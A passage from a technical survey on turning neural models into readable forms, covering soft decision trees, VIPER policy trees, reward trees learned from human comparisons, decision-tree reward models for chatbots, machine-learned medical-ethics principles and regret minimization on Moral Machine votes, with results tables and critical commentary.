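where *x* is the image, *w* the filter, *b* the constant, and β a setting that makes the decisions sharper or softer. If β is 1 and the total is 2, the image goes right with probability 0.88 and left with probability 0.12. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of reaching the leaf at its end. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits, whatever the image looks like, and Frosst and Hinton call the leaves "bigots" for that reason.

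Because routing is probabilistic, a small change in any weight changes the output slightly, so gradient descent can train all the nodes together, as in a neural network. Ordinary tree learners instead choose one question at a time and never revise earlier choices. Without a penalty that pushed each node to use both of its branches about equally, some nodes sent almost every image the same way and training stalled.

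The distilled tree learned from a blend of the true labels and the network's output probabilities. For an untidy handwritten 3, the true label is just "3", but a network might assign 85% probability to 3 and 12% to 8. These probabilities help most near the bottom of the tree, where few images are left to learn from.

Frosst and Hinton tried this on MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits), on final outcomes of the board game Connect 4, and on numerical measurements of printed letters. The trees were eight questions deep, or nine for the letters.

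| Task | Network accuracy (%) | Tree trained on true labels (%) | Distilled tree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.21 | 94.45 | 96.76 |
| Connect 4 | not reported | 78.63 | 80.60 |
| Letters | 95.9 | 78.0 | 81.0 |

Distillation helped every time, as TREPAN's results would suggest. It closed about half the gap between the tree and the network on digits, but only 3 points of a nearly 18-point gap on letters.

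These figures are all accuracies. Frosst and Hinton did not report fidelity, but their digit results limit it to a narrow range. On 10,000 test images the network made 79 mistakes and the distilled tree made 324, so the two must have agreed on between 95.97% and 97.55% of the images. As with TREPAN's promoter trees, this doesn't show how many of the network's mistakes the tree repeated, which could be anywhere from none to all 79.

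### Is a filter a readable rule?

Some of the filters in a distilled tree are easy to interpret. Frosst and Hinton show a tree of depth four that classifies handwritten digits. At one of its lowest nodes, the only likely digits left are 3 and 8, and the filter has two patches where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. In their Connect 4 tree, the top filter separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games played in the center.

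These sentences are the researchers' interpretations of pictures, though, and the researchers did not test whether the nodes behave as described on new images. The actual rule at each node is a weighted sum over 784 pixels. The printed tree has 15 filters, but the tree that reached 96.76% accuracy has 255 filters and about 200,000 weights. Towell and Shavlik thought that even a network with 3,000 connections needed translating into a more readable form.

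Explaining one decision is easier, since it involves only the eight filters on the path to the most probable leaf. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but it makes every filter in the tree contribute to every answer. Frosst and Hinton therefore used only the most probable leaf, to keep the explanation short. The same choice does much more harm when the tree supplies a reward.

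Soft trees are still used for problems with a few named inputs. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) distills a neural heating controller into trees of 3 to 31 decision nodes. Trees grown step by step came closer to the neural controller's performance than full trees fixed in advance with the same number of nodes.

### Copying a player without drifting

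A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, or state. Reinforcement learning produces policies as networks, and *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) turned them into decision trees, mainly so that software could prove properties of the trees.

The obvious method is to record the network playing and fit a tree to the recorded states and actions, but the tree's errors compound during play. Suppose the game is Pong and the network always keeps its paddle close to the ball, so the recordings contain hardly any states in which the paddle is far away. When the tree makes one small error, the paddle ends up somewhere the recordings do not cover. The tree's next action is then little better than a guess, which leads to an even stranger state. Errors don't compound this way in a tree that classifies digits, because its answer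 for one image has no effect on the next image.

An earlier method called DAgger fixes the drift by running the tree and recording the states it reaches. Researchers label each state with the action the network would have taken, add these examples to the training data, and fit a new tree. After several rounds, the data includes the situations that the tree's own errors lead to. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled about 40,000 small policies from neural ones. On simple control tasks and simulated robots, DAgger clearly beat fitting to recordings of the neural policies.

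Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, VIPER, adds a weight to each state for how much a wrong action there would cost:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a).

VIPER weights each state by V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the network, V(s) is the expected total reward from following the network throughout, and the minimum is over all available actions. In an invented Pong example, if the ball is far away and the three moves are worth 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90, the weight is 0.02. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the moves are worth 0.9, 0.9 and −1, the weight is 1.9. Before each fit, VIPER resamples its training data in proportion to these weights, so the second state is drawn 95 times as often as the first.

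The paper uses a small constructed game to show why this matters. A player moves along a line for at most 30 steps. A prize worth 30 lies down a side turning near the left end, and a prize worth slightly less lies at the right end. The best policy is to go left and take the turning. Always going left matches the best policy everywhere except at the turning but wins nothing, while always going right differs from it almost everywhere but wins more than 29. The always-left policy therefore has higher fidelity, even though it performs far worse. Fidelity also made the exchange-rate tree in the previous section look worse than it was.

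In Atari Pong, VIPER ran for 80 rounds of ten games and produced a 769-node tree that won every point, as the network had. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER's tree had 127 nodes and DAgger's had 3,459. On a harder problem, controlling a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored a little below the network (4,014 against 4,189).

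The network took the screen's pixels as input, but the tree took seven numbers, including the ball's position and speed, which other software had extracted from the image. VIPER cannot find such quantities itself. Kohler and colleagues did the same for their Atari games, using versions that list the objects on the screen. People designed the features in these trees, and a distilled tree can describe the network's behavior only in terms of those features.

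### What a tree lets people prove

A decision tree over a few numbers divides the possible states into simple regions and assigns one action to each. One can then write "the player loses" as a set of linear constraints and use a solver to check whether any state satisfies them.

Bastani and colleagues used a solver to check a decision tree that VIPER extracted for a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 test games. They tried to prove that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps, which would mean it keeps returning forever. The solver found a counterexample in which the ball started near the edge of the screen and the paddle wobbled back and forth and missed it. After they either added one node at the top of the tree or made the paddle slightly longer, the solver proved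 in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

The distillation introduced this flaw, which the original network did not have. The proof therefore doesn't establish whether the network is safe, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the network has other flaws. The proof is useful only if the tree replaces the network, as they intended, but nobody proposes to replace a chatbot's reward model with a 31-node tree.

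They also measured how far a state can shift before the chosen action changes. This took under three seconds per state for the Atari Pong tree. For a comparable network, a leading verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. For balancing a pole on a moving cart, a tree with a single question got the maximum score. Using a linear approximation of the physics, the solver proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps.

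### Traceable is not the same as readable

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER does little to keep its trees readable. Anyone can trace the rules that led to an action, but people cannot work through a deep tree mentally.

That criticism seems right about the tree as a whole but a bit unfair about single decisions. The Pong trees were at most 16 questions deep, so even the 769-node tree needs no more than 16 comparisons to choose a move. Kohler and colleagues measure these two kinds of difficulty separately. They rewrite each policy as a plain step-by-step program, then measure how long it takes to produce one action and the program's size in bytes. A tree can be quick to run but very long to read, and an auditor looking for hidden biases has to read all of it.

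Decision trees small enough to read often only roughly approximate the original model. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a neural controller for an electricity grid into a tree with 100 leaves, which matched the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states.

The tree may also depend on which examples happened to be sampled. *Approximation Trees* (2018) points out that a small change in the data can change a question near the top, and then everything below it changes too. It therefore generates enough extra examples from the network that a repeat run would very probably pick the same questions. When *CDT* (Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) repeatedly distilled the same game-playing policies, the trees differed markedly from run to run, and so did their rankings of which features mattered. A single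 tree with high fidelity may therefore be only one of many possible explanations of the network.

### From comparisons to a reward tree

A readable reward function would be much more useful than a policy tree for checking whether a system has learned what people wanted, because it describes what the agent is trained to achieve rather than what it does. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) builds a reward function as a tree directly from human comparisons. The tree describes those comparison labels, so the method is not distillation of a network.

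People compare two clips of an agent's behavior and mark the better one. A clip contains many moments, and the tree has to give a reward to each of them. The method has four steps:

1. **Score the clips.** A close relative of the Bradley-Terry model turns the comparisons into one score per clip.
2. **Share out each score.** Every moment in a clip gets an equal share. The value of a leaf is the average share of all the moments that fall into it.
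3. **Grow the tree.** The program tries every feature and threshold, such as "distance to goal below 1.16", and adds the question that does most to separate high shares from low ones.
4. **Prune it.** The program removes questions one at a time and keeps the size that best predicts the comparisons, after a charge for every leaf.

Suppose two invented clips of ten moments each have scores of 8 and 2. Each moment in the better clip gets 0.8, and each moment in the worse one gets 0.2. The tree splits the moments by asking "near the goal?", and the better clip spends six moments near the goal while the worse one spends two. The "near" leaf is then worth the average of its moments, (6 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2) / 8 = 0.65, and the "far" leaf is worth (4 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2) / 12 = 0.40. Adding up the leaf values gives the clips 5.5 and 4.5, so the tree ranks them correctly but understates the gap.

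Equal sharing is crude because the program cannot identify which moments led to the preference. Anything that tends to happen in preferred clips therefore gets some reward.

### Agents trained on reward trees

Bewley and Lecue used about 600 comparisons, roughly an hour of a person's time, for each of four simulated tasks. When a program labelled the comparisons using the true reward, agents trained on the tree's reward did as well as an agent trained on the true reward in two tasks and slightly worse in the other two.

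Reward trees learned from 62 people's labels worked on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft, and failed on the others. In one of these, a car had to reach a randomly placed goal. The car always started facing right, so most of the successful clips showed it driving straight ahead. The tree therefore rewarded staying in a narrow corridor, and the trained car sometimes drove straight on when the goal was behind it. The researchers could see what had gone wrong because the corridor appeared in the tree as two thresholds on vertical position. Rewarding something that merely accompanies success is called causal confusion.

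One participant also gave feedback while an agent was learning to land. After the first 100 episodes the researchers froze the tree, which rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the agent learned to crash. When they then spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the new tree penalized fast descent and the agent landed softly.

*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) compares trees with neural rewards, which the work above does not. It uses three simulated aircraft tasks: flying in formation with another jet, chasing it, and landing. A program again supplied the labels, for 1,000 comparisons per run. The figures below are medians of ten runs. A score of 0 means the agent did as well as one with access to the true reward, 1 means it did no better than random flying, and a negative score means it beat the agent with the true reward.

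| Task | Neural reward | Tree grown to order pairs correctly | Tree grown by the 2021 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

Agents trained on the neural reward always outperformed those trained on the trees, but with the improved growing rule the gap was small, and the trees had only about 20 leaves. On Follow and Land, the improved trees predicted the preference comparisons better than the networks did, but the agents trained on them still flew worse. Accuracy on preference pairs is evidently an imperfect guide to how well a reward works for training.

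One Chase tree with 17 leaves recovers only part of the true reward. The true reward heavily penalizes flying below an altitude of 50, and the tree has that threshold. The true reward also favors a distance of 20 from the other jet, but the lowest distance threshold in the tree is 43.3. Bewley and colleagues could make this comparison because they had written the true reward themselves. With human labels, there would be no known reward to compare the tree against.

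### Reward trees on raw pixels

All of those trees used named measurements, like altitude and distance. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, removed the need for named measurements by using Frosst and Hinton's soft nodes. Their tree outputs a reward for each moment, and gradient descent fits the whole tree to the comparisons using the same Bradley-Terry loss as an ordinary reward model.

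Their clearest result is on the pole-balancing task, where the input is two numbers. A program labeled clips as better if the pole stayed up and the cart stayed on its track. In the training clips the pole nearly always fell before the cart ran off, so the labels contained little information about the track. The learned tree had three questions and relied almost entirely on the angle of the pole. From the usual starting position, agents trained on the tree scored a perfect 200, while agents trained on a neural reward averaged 156.3. When the cart started at the edge of the track, agents trained on the tree scored 7.7 and those trained on the neural reward 20.7, while an agent trained on the true reward scored 172.0.

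Kalra and Brown call this "silent misalignment" because performance did not reveal the problem. The tree and the network had learned nearly the same wrong reward, but the tree's version was visible before anyone trained an agent, which is the best argument for reward trees in this literature.

Distilling rewards into trees works less well as the input gets bigger. In a grid world where each square showed a handwritten digit and the digit was the reward, agents using a tree that combined all its leaves earned 97.3% of the best possible return, against 97.7% with a network. Taking the reward from a single leaf, which a person can trace, lowered this to 92.9%. That tree was four questions deep, and Kalra and Brown found it hard to say exactly how it sorted the digits.

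On two Atari games, the tree rewards did much worse than neural rewards. The average over the middle half of the runs was at best 29.3 on Breakout, compared with 48.9 for a neural reward, and 94.9 on Beam Rider, compared with 254.9. Kalra and Brown interpreted each node by looking at the frames it sent most confidently left and right. On Beam Rider, they noticed that the tree gave no reward to frames with a yellow flash, which appears both when the player destroys an enemy and when the player loses a life. Agents trained on this reward hid at one end of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on the neural reward did the same, but Kalra and Brown discovered this only by running them. Pixel nodes can therefore expose a mistake, provided that someone correctly guesses what a few frames have in common.

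### When the input is text

Kalra and Brown suggested distilling existing neural reward models into trees and extending the idea to the reward models behind chatbots. Nobody appears to have published a strict version of this, in which a tree learns to reproduce a language reward model's own scores or choices.

The closest attempt is a reward model that Li (2025) built for the RLHFlow project. Li took an ordinary reward model with 27 billion parameters and retrained its last layer on a public dataset to rate responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each preference pair, the network rates both responses, and a decision tree of depth three uses the differences between the ratings to predict which response people preferred. The tree is readable, but it depends on the network's ratings, and it was trained on human labels rather than to match the original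 reward model.

Li's decision-tree reward model scored 95.4 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, up from 94.3 for the model it started from. This put it first on the leaderboard in January 2025. An 8-billion-parameter version improved from 93.1 to 94.5. Li takes these results as evidence that the trees capture human preferences, but the new models were also trained on extra ratings, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the trees.

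The tree has at most seven questions, and anyone can read them. But the top question is whether one response is more helpful than the other, sometimes by as little as 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the 27-billion-parameter network produces the helpfulness scores. Saying that people prefer the more helpful answer is close to saying that they prefer the better one. Nearly everything an auditor would want to know depends on how the network assigns those scores, which the tree does not show.

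Li also fit trees to the choices of language models acting as judges, using the same kinds of ratings, this time from human annotators. This is distillation in the strict sense, though of LLM judges rather than reward models. GPT-4o's tree split on helpfulness, then correctness, then coherence, like the tree for human labels. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, split first on verbosity, which is a more useful finding because verbosity is closer to something a person can check. But the judges were inconsistent: when Li showed them each pair twice with the order swapped, even the most consistent model made the same choice less than 80% of the time.

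Instead of using a fixed list of ratings, a tree can split on plain-language questions. In *ACT* (Agentic Classification Tree, 2025), each node is a yes-or-no question that a language model answers after reading the text. Such a tree needs no measurements prepared in advance, and a reader can understand each question without looking at weights or pictures.

A network still answers the tree's questions, and different networks answer them differently. *SemTree* (2026) compiles an LLM judge's decisions into a tree of this kind. The tree reached 67.70% accuracy with about three questions per case, almost the same as the 68.23% the judge got by deciding directly. But a tree fitted to another judge's answers got only 47.87% when this judge answered its questions. The questions were just as readable, but the new judge's answers sent cases down the wrong branches. Building a new tree from this judge's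 own answers raised accuracy to 64.39%, and adding a round of questions raised it to 67.70%.

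## Moral principles drawn from verdicts: medical ethics and the Moral Machine

Moral philosophers have long derived principles from verdicts by hand. They judge particular cases, look for a principle that implies those verdicts, test it on new cases, and revise the principle or the verdict when they conflict. John Rawls called this reflective equilibrium. Two groups of researchers have used software for part of this work, one starting from four verdicts in medical ethics and the other from 15 million votes about self-driving cars.

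### Scoring a refusal of treatment

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers on whether to accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

The researchers scored each action on three duties: preventing harm, doing good, and respecting the patient's autonomy. The philosopher W. D. Ross called duties like these prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case, and the researchers intended MedEthEx to supply one.

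Scores run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. In one case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give a few more months of fairly painless life, convinced against clear evidence that the cancer is gone. Trying again to persuade the patient scores +1 on harm, +1 on benefit and −1 on autonomy, while accepting the refusal scores −1, −1 and +1. The verdict is to try again. Subtracting the wrong action's scores from the right action's gives (2, 2, −2), a positive example of "this action is better than that one". Swapping the actions gives a negative example, (−2, −2, 2).

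MedEthEx learned from four such verdicts:

| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A drug that would only ease a virus's symptoms, because of false rumors | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy, because of a belief that the cancer is gone | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
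| Safe surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, probably because of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

### Searching for clauses

The learning method is inductive logic programming, which looks for logical rules that hold for every positive example and no negative one. Here a rule is a list of clauses, each of which sets a minimum for each of the three differences. One action is better than another if the pair satisfies at least one clause.

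*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes the search used by MedEthEx's successor. The program starts with a single clause whose minimums are as low as possible, so everything satisfies it. It then raises the minimums until no negative example satisfies the clause. If this also excludes some positive examples, the program adds another clause, again starting with the lowest minimums. It stops when every positive example satisfies at least one clause and no negative example satisfies any.

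The same logic explains the MedEthEx clause that covers the chemotherapy case. The clause must admit (2, 2, −2) and reject (0, 2, −2), the virus case with its actions swapped. These differ only on harm, so the minimum for harm must rise to at least 1. The clause must also reject (4, 4, −3), the antibiotic case with its actions swapped, so the minimum for autonomy must be −2. No case requires a minimum for benefit, so the program leaves it at −4.

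MedEthEx found four clauses that amount to one principle. When a patient refuses treatment, a health worker should try to change the patient's mind if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or a severe loss of benefit. Otherwise the health worker should accept the refusal.

### How much the scoring settled in advance

Anderson and colleagues were encouraged that four verdicts gave a principle covering all 18 cases of the dilemma. There are so few cases because the scoring describes a refusal only by how much harm it risks (none, some or severe), how much benefit it gives up (also three levels), and whether it is fully autonomous.

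Twelve of the other 14 answers follow from the four verdicts without any search, on the common-sense assumption that accepting a refusal remains right when less is at stake and trying again remains right when more is at stake. In the antibiotic case, the stakes are as high as the scale allows and the verdict is still to accept the refusal, so accepting must be right in all nine fully autonomous cases. By the same reasoning, the other three verdicts settle seven of the remaining nine cases. The two open cases are those in which a refusal that is not fully autonomous risks some or severe harm but gives up no benefit.

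The program recommends trying again in both cases, because the chemotherapy clause sets no minimum for benefit. The researchers acknowledge that other sets of clauses would fit their verdicts equally well, and that their program favors clauses that restrict as few duties as possible. They present the principle as support for Ross's view that violating the duty not to harm is worse than violating the duty to do good. The principle supports that view only if mild harm alone justifies trying again, since a mild loss of benefit alone does not. None of the four verdicts concerns mild harm alone, so the asymmetry comes from the program's preference for clauses that restrict few duties. The researchers do not report asking ethicists outside the project about such a case.

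The scale also affected the form of the principle. Anderson and colleagues rejected the simpler idea of giving each duty a weight and adding up the weighted scores, and on their scale no weights reproduce their four verdicts. In the antibiotic case, 3 points of autonomy have to outweigh 4 of harm and 4 of benefit, so the weight on autonomy must be over a third larger than the weights on harm and benefit combined. In the chemotherapy case, 2 points each of harm and benefit have to outweigh 2 of autonomy, so the weight on autonomy must be smaller than the other two combined. But if a fully autonomous refusal made a difference of 7 points instead of 3, weights of 1.1 for harm, 0.6 for benefit and 1 for autonomy would reproduce the program's answers in all 18 cases.

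People make much of the moral judgment when they assign the scores. Under the researchers' criteria, a refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of influences such as pain, irrational fears, and values that are likely to change. Someone has to judge that a refusal on religious grounds meets these criteria and a refusal out of resignation does not. After that, applying the principle requires little further judgment. The verdicts came from a book by the bioethicists Buchanan and Brock and from the project's ethicist.

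### GenEth and its test

GenEth starts with no duties, which partly solves the problem of a fixed list. An ethicist enters cases one at a time and names the features that matter in each. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program flags a contradiction, and the ethicist has to name a feature that tells them apart or use a wider scale. But the program can detect a missing feature only when leaving it out produces a contradiction, which rarely happens with a handful of cases.

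In one example, an automated system has to decide whether to take control of a car from its driver. Six cases produced a principle with five clauses. Taking control is better if it does more to keep the car in its lane, for example, or if it does more to prevent a collision. Suppose taking control would avoid a collision by leaving the lane. Taking control is then better under the collision clause, but leaving the driver in charge is better under the lane clause. The principle is consistent with all six cases but gives contradictory answers in this one. Anderson and Anderson warn that a principle drawn from so few cases does not cover every interaction, and they expect further cases to refine it.

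They checked GenEth's principles with what they called an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists answered 28 questions from four areas: reminding patients to take medication, responding to refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's, and on every question a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program.

The result is weaker than it looks, because about 60% of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from, and on those it was bound to give the verdict it had been taught. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or 85%. Anderson and Anderson expected higher agreement if the questions were reworded to bring out the relevant ethical features. They are probably right, but the rewording would also steer the ethicists toward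 the program's list of features, which is one of the things an outside test should examine.

### From four verdicts to 15 million votes

The Moral Machine website showed visitors a self-driving car that was about to kill someone and asked whom it should spare. It collected about 40 million decisions from over 200 countries. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, either by staying in its lane or by swerving. They wanted principles that describe how people choose, which may differ from how people ought to choose.

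Their explicit model gives each group a value:

value = Σ uᵢ × nᵢ + Σ λₘ × fₘ.

In the first sum, nᵢ is the number of characters of type *i* in the group, and uᵢ is how much people value that type. There are 20 types, including girl, female doctor, criminal and dog. In the second sum, fₘ is 1 if moral principle *m* applies to the group and 0 if it does not, and λₘ is the strength of the principle. The values of the two groups are the scores in a Bradley-Terry model, so each score is broken into readable parts.

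The first version had two principles, one against saving a group if the car would have to swerve and another against saving people who cross illegally. The researchers fitted these and the 20 character values, 22 numbers in all, to the votes. The model predicted 75.6% of the choices in dilemmas not used in the fitting. Character values alone gave 71.9%, and the two principles alone gave 63.0%.

They also trained a neural network with over 3,000 weights on the same votes. The network did worse than the explicit model on small samples but overtook it with enough data, reaching 76.8%. The votes therefore contained regularities that the explicit model's 22 numbers did not capture.

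### Why compare with the network and not with the votes

A model's largest errors, which people usually look at to improve it, are mostly noise when the dataset is large and has many rare cases.

Suppose that ten people vote on each of 10,000 rare dilemmas, and that in each one 20% of all people would choose to hit the left group, as the explicit model predicts. In about 64 of the dilemmas, six or more of the ten voters will choose the left group by chance, so the model will seem to be off by at least 40 percentage points. Suppose there are also 20 dilemmas where the model predicts 20% but the true figure is 40%. Only about three of these will get six or more votes for the left group. A researcher who reads through the largest errors will therefore find about 67 dilemmas, and the model will be wrong about only three or so of them.

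A neural network learns from the 200 votes on the 20 similar dilemmas together. Those votes are enough for it to predict a share near 40% for these dilemmas, and it predicts about 20% for the rest. Sorting the dilemmas by the gap between the two models' predictions puts the 20 real mistakes at the top.

Agrawal and colleagues express this as a comparison of two squared errors. Let *f* be the true share of people who make a choice, *g* the explicit model's prediction, *h* the network's prediction, and *y* the observed votes, with noise of variance σ². Then, on average,

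(y − g)² = (f − g)² + σ²,

(h − g)² = (f − g)² + 2(f − g)(h − f) + (h − f)².

In both lines, we want to know (f − g)², the explicit model's real error. The votes add noise to it, and the network adds its own errors. With enough data, the network's extra terms total less than σ², the noise from the votes, and the network becomes the better guide. Since nobody knows *f*, the researchers' rule of thumb was to trust the network once it predicted better than the explicit model.

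The middle term in the second line is a problem when the network makes the same mistake as the explicit model, because the gap between them closes and the mistake disappears from the list. The method can only find patterns that the network has learned and the explicit model has missed.

The first explicit model disagreed most with the votes on a dilemma in which a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and the alternative was to hit a dog and three cats. Of 649 voters, 99.4% let the car kill the people. The explicit model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 closely similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of voters made that choice, so the network was almost certainly nearer the truth than the recorded vote. Chance would move the share by only a point or two in a sample of 649, so something was probably wrong with those records. The network was the better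 guide because it had learned from the neighboring dilemmas, but for the same reason it would also miss a dilemma that people really did treat as an exception.

### The loop

Agrawal and colleagues call their method scientific regret minimization, because it penalizes a model only for errors it could have avoided. It has five steps:

1. Train a neural network on the choices.
2. Fit the explicit model to the same choices.
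3. List the dilemmas where the two models' predictions differ most.
4. Read the list, work out what the dilemmas have in common, and write it as a new principle.
5. Add the principle, fit the explicit model again, and repeat until it predicts as well as the network.

The network only helps people decide which principles to add. The weights on those principles come from the human votes, so this is not distillation, and the relevant measure is accuracy in predicting those votes rather than fidelity to the network.

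The first list was full of dilemmas in which the car was heading for a person crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal crossing legally. Most people chose to swerve. The explicit model often predicted the opposite because its combined penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the extra value it gave a person over an animal. The researchers added a principle that humans come before animals whatever the circumstances. The next cluster led to a principle favoring the young over the old.

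The Moral Machine's designers had built both contrasts into the website, along with four others: more lives against fewer, fit against fat, female against male, and high status against low. Agrawal and colleagues added all six at once. In later rounds they separated groups such as doctors and pregnant women, split the age groups more finely, and added combinations of principles, such as "the car is heading for humans who are crossing illegally, and the alternative is animals".

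| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Character values and two principles | 75.6 | 0.814 |
| Plus the six contrasts | 76.0 | 0.823 |
| Plus further groups | 76.4 | 0.825 |
| Plus two-way combinations | 76.4 | 0.829 |
| Plus three-way combinations | 76.8 | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8 | 0.833 |

The final model matched the network's accuracy and nearly matched its AUC. As a control, the researchers gave an automatic selection method every two-way and three-way combination of the original features. It kept 181 of them and reached 75.8% accuracy, lower than the explicit model's after one round. A contrast such as all humans on one side and all animals on the other involves about 20 features, so a search over small combinations cannot find it.

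These gains are small. Measured against the network as the best predictor, the 22-number model was already about 96% complete, and four rounds added 1.2 points of accuracy. The researchers also estimated an upper limit on accuracy of 80.4% by predicting the majority choice in each dilemma from the votes. That limit is too high because it was calculated on the same votes being predicted, but the network may also have missed something, which the loop would never find.

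The final model has 211 weights. Agrawal and colleagues call it entirely interpretable, and anyone can trace how it reaches a prediction, but individual weights are easy to misread. For example, a dog has a value of 0.333 and a man 0.339. These are close because a separate weight of 1.034 for humans against animals captures most of the difference in how people valued them.

### Testing the new principles on new people

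Agrawal and colleagues preregistered predictions about three effects to check that the added principles did not merely fit chance patterns in the votes. They then tested the predictions on 2,086 new participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

The explicit model's principle that humans come before animals needed an exception for criminals. In the new experiment, participants chose whether to save a dog or a person. When the person was crossing legally in the car's path, 65% saved a criminal, compared with 88% for a homeless man and 87% for an old man. All 18 comparisons of this kind were statistically significant in the predicted direction.

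**Benefit of the doubt.** When there was no crossing signal, voters treated a woman or an athlete in the car's path as halfway between a legal and an illegal crosser, but treated a man or a large person almost like an illegal crosser. All eight predictions about this held up, four of a difference and four of no difference.

**Children.** In the Moral Machine data, voters penalized a group less for crossing illegally if it contained only children than if an adult was with them. Three of the four predicted differences were significant, and seven of the eight predicted non-differences were not. However, the preprint's supplementary tables show the differences in opposite directions for Moral Machine voters and the new participants. In one comparison, Moral Machine voters saved the illegally crossing child more often when it was alone than when it was with an adult (72% against 60%), while the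 new participants saved the child less often when it was alone (75% against 81%). Either the column headings are swapped in one table or the effect did not replicate.

The experiments are good evidence that the effect involving criminals, at least, is a regular feature of how people answer these questions. They are weaker evidence for the researchers' explanation that people exclude criminals from the protection they give other humans, because the participants only made choices and did not give reasons.

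The website's design also limited what anyone could find, much as the list of duties limited MedEthEx. The network and the explicit model both received only counts of each of the 20 characters, the position of the car and the crossing signal. If the look of the pictures influenced voters, neither model could show it.

### Where the method has gone since

*Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) identifies two obstacles that have kept scientific regret minimization from spreading. The method needs a large dataset to train the predictive model, and the patterns in the resulting list of errors can be hard to spot. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) addressed the first obstacle by fine-tuning a language model on over 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments to create Centaur. They could then use Centaur as the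 reference for an experiment with fewer than 100 participants.

In that experiment, people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had each rated as good or bad. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, read the choices and proposed a rule: pick the product with more good ratings, and in a tie follow the most reliable expert. Binz and colleagues turned the rule into a formula and looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, the participant had picked the product with fewer good ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert. Replacing the either-or rule with a weighted average of its two parts improved the formula's score from 181.7 to 71.7 (lower is better), compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

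A short, readable model cannot always match a predictive model's accuracy in this way. Peterson, Griffiths and a co-author have since argued from learning theory that turning a predictive model into an equally accurate interpretable one is sometimes computationally intractable. Golea found much the same for extracting rules from neural networks.

A reward model trained on preference labels pools evidence from many noisy comparisons that almost never recur, as Agrawal and colleagues' network does with the votes. This is a reason to extract principles from the model's scores even when the labels are available, and OpenAI has since compared rubrics fitted to the scores with rubrics fitted to the labels. But if the goal is to learn what the annotators preferred, this reason fails where the reward model has biases of its own.

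## Preference models built from named features

Each weight in Agrawal and colleagues' model of moral choices belonged to a named feature, so the model needed no extraction. Researchers can build a reward model for chatbot replies in the same way, by choosing readable features and then learning from preference pairs how much each one counts. Features are harder to measure for replies than for traffic dilemmas. A program can count the pedestrians in a dilemma, but whether a reply is clear or accurate is a matter of judgment, and in most of this work a language model makes that judgment.

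### Fourteen features and their weights

In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) chose 13 features by hand for a preference model, which is another name for a reward model. Six cover whether a reply is helpful, specific, factually correct, relevant and detailed enough, and whether it reflects what the user wants. Two cover whether it is easy to understand and easy to read. The other five are faults: bias, repetition, excessive length, and ignoring the user's context or personal preferences. The length of the reply is a fourteenth feature.

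A language model reads the conversation and rates the reply on one feature at a time, from 1 to 10. For the faults, 10 means that the fault is absent. The researchers used two raters, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They rescaled each feature's ratings to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a logistic regression then learned one weight per feature from the preference pairs:

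P(a beats b) = sigmoid(Σ λ_c × (r_c(a) − r_c(b))),

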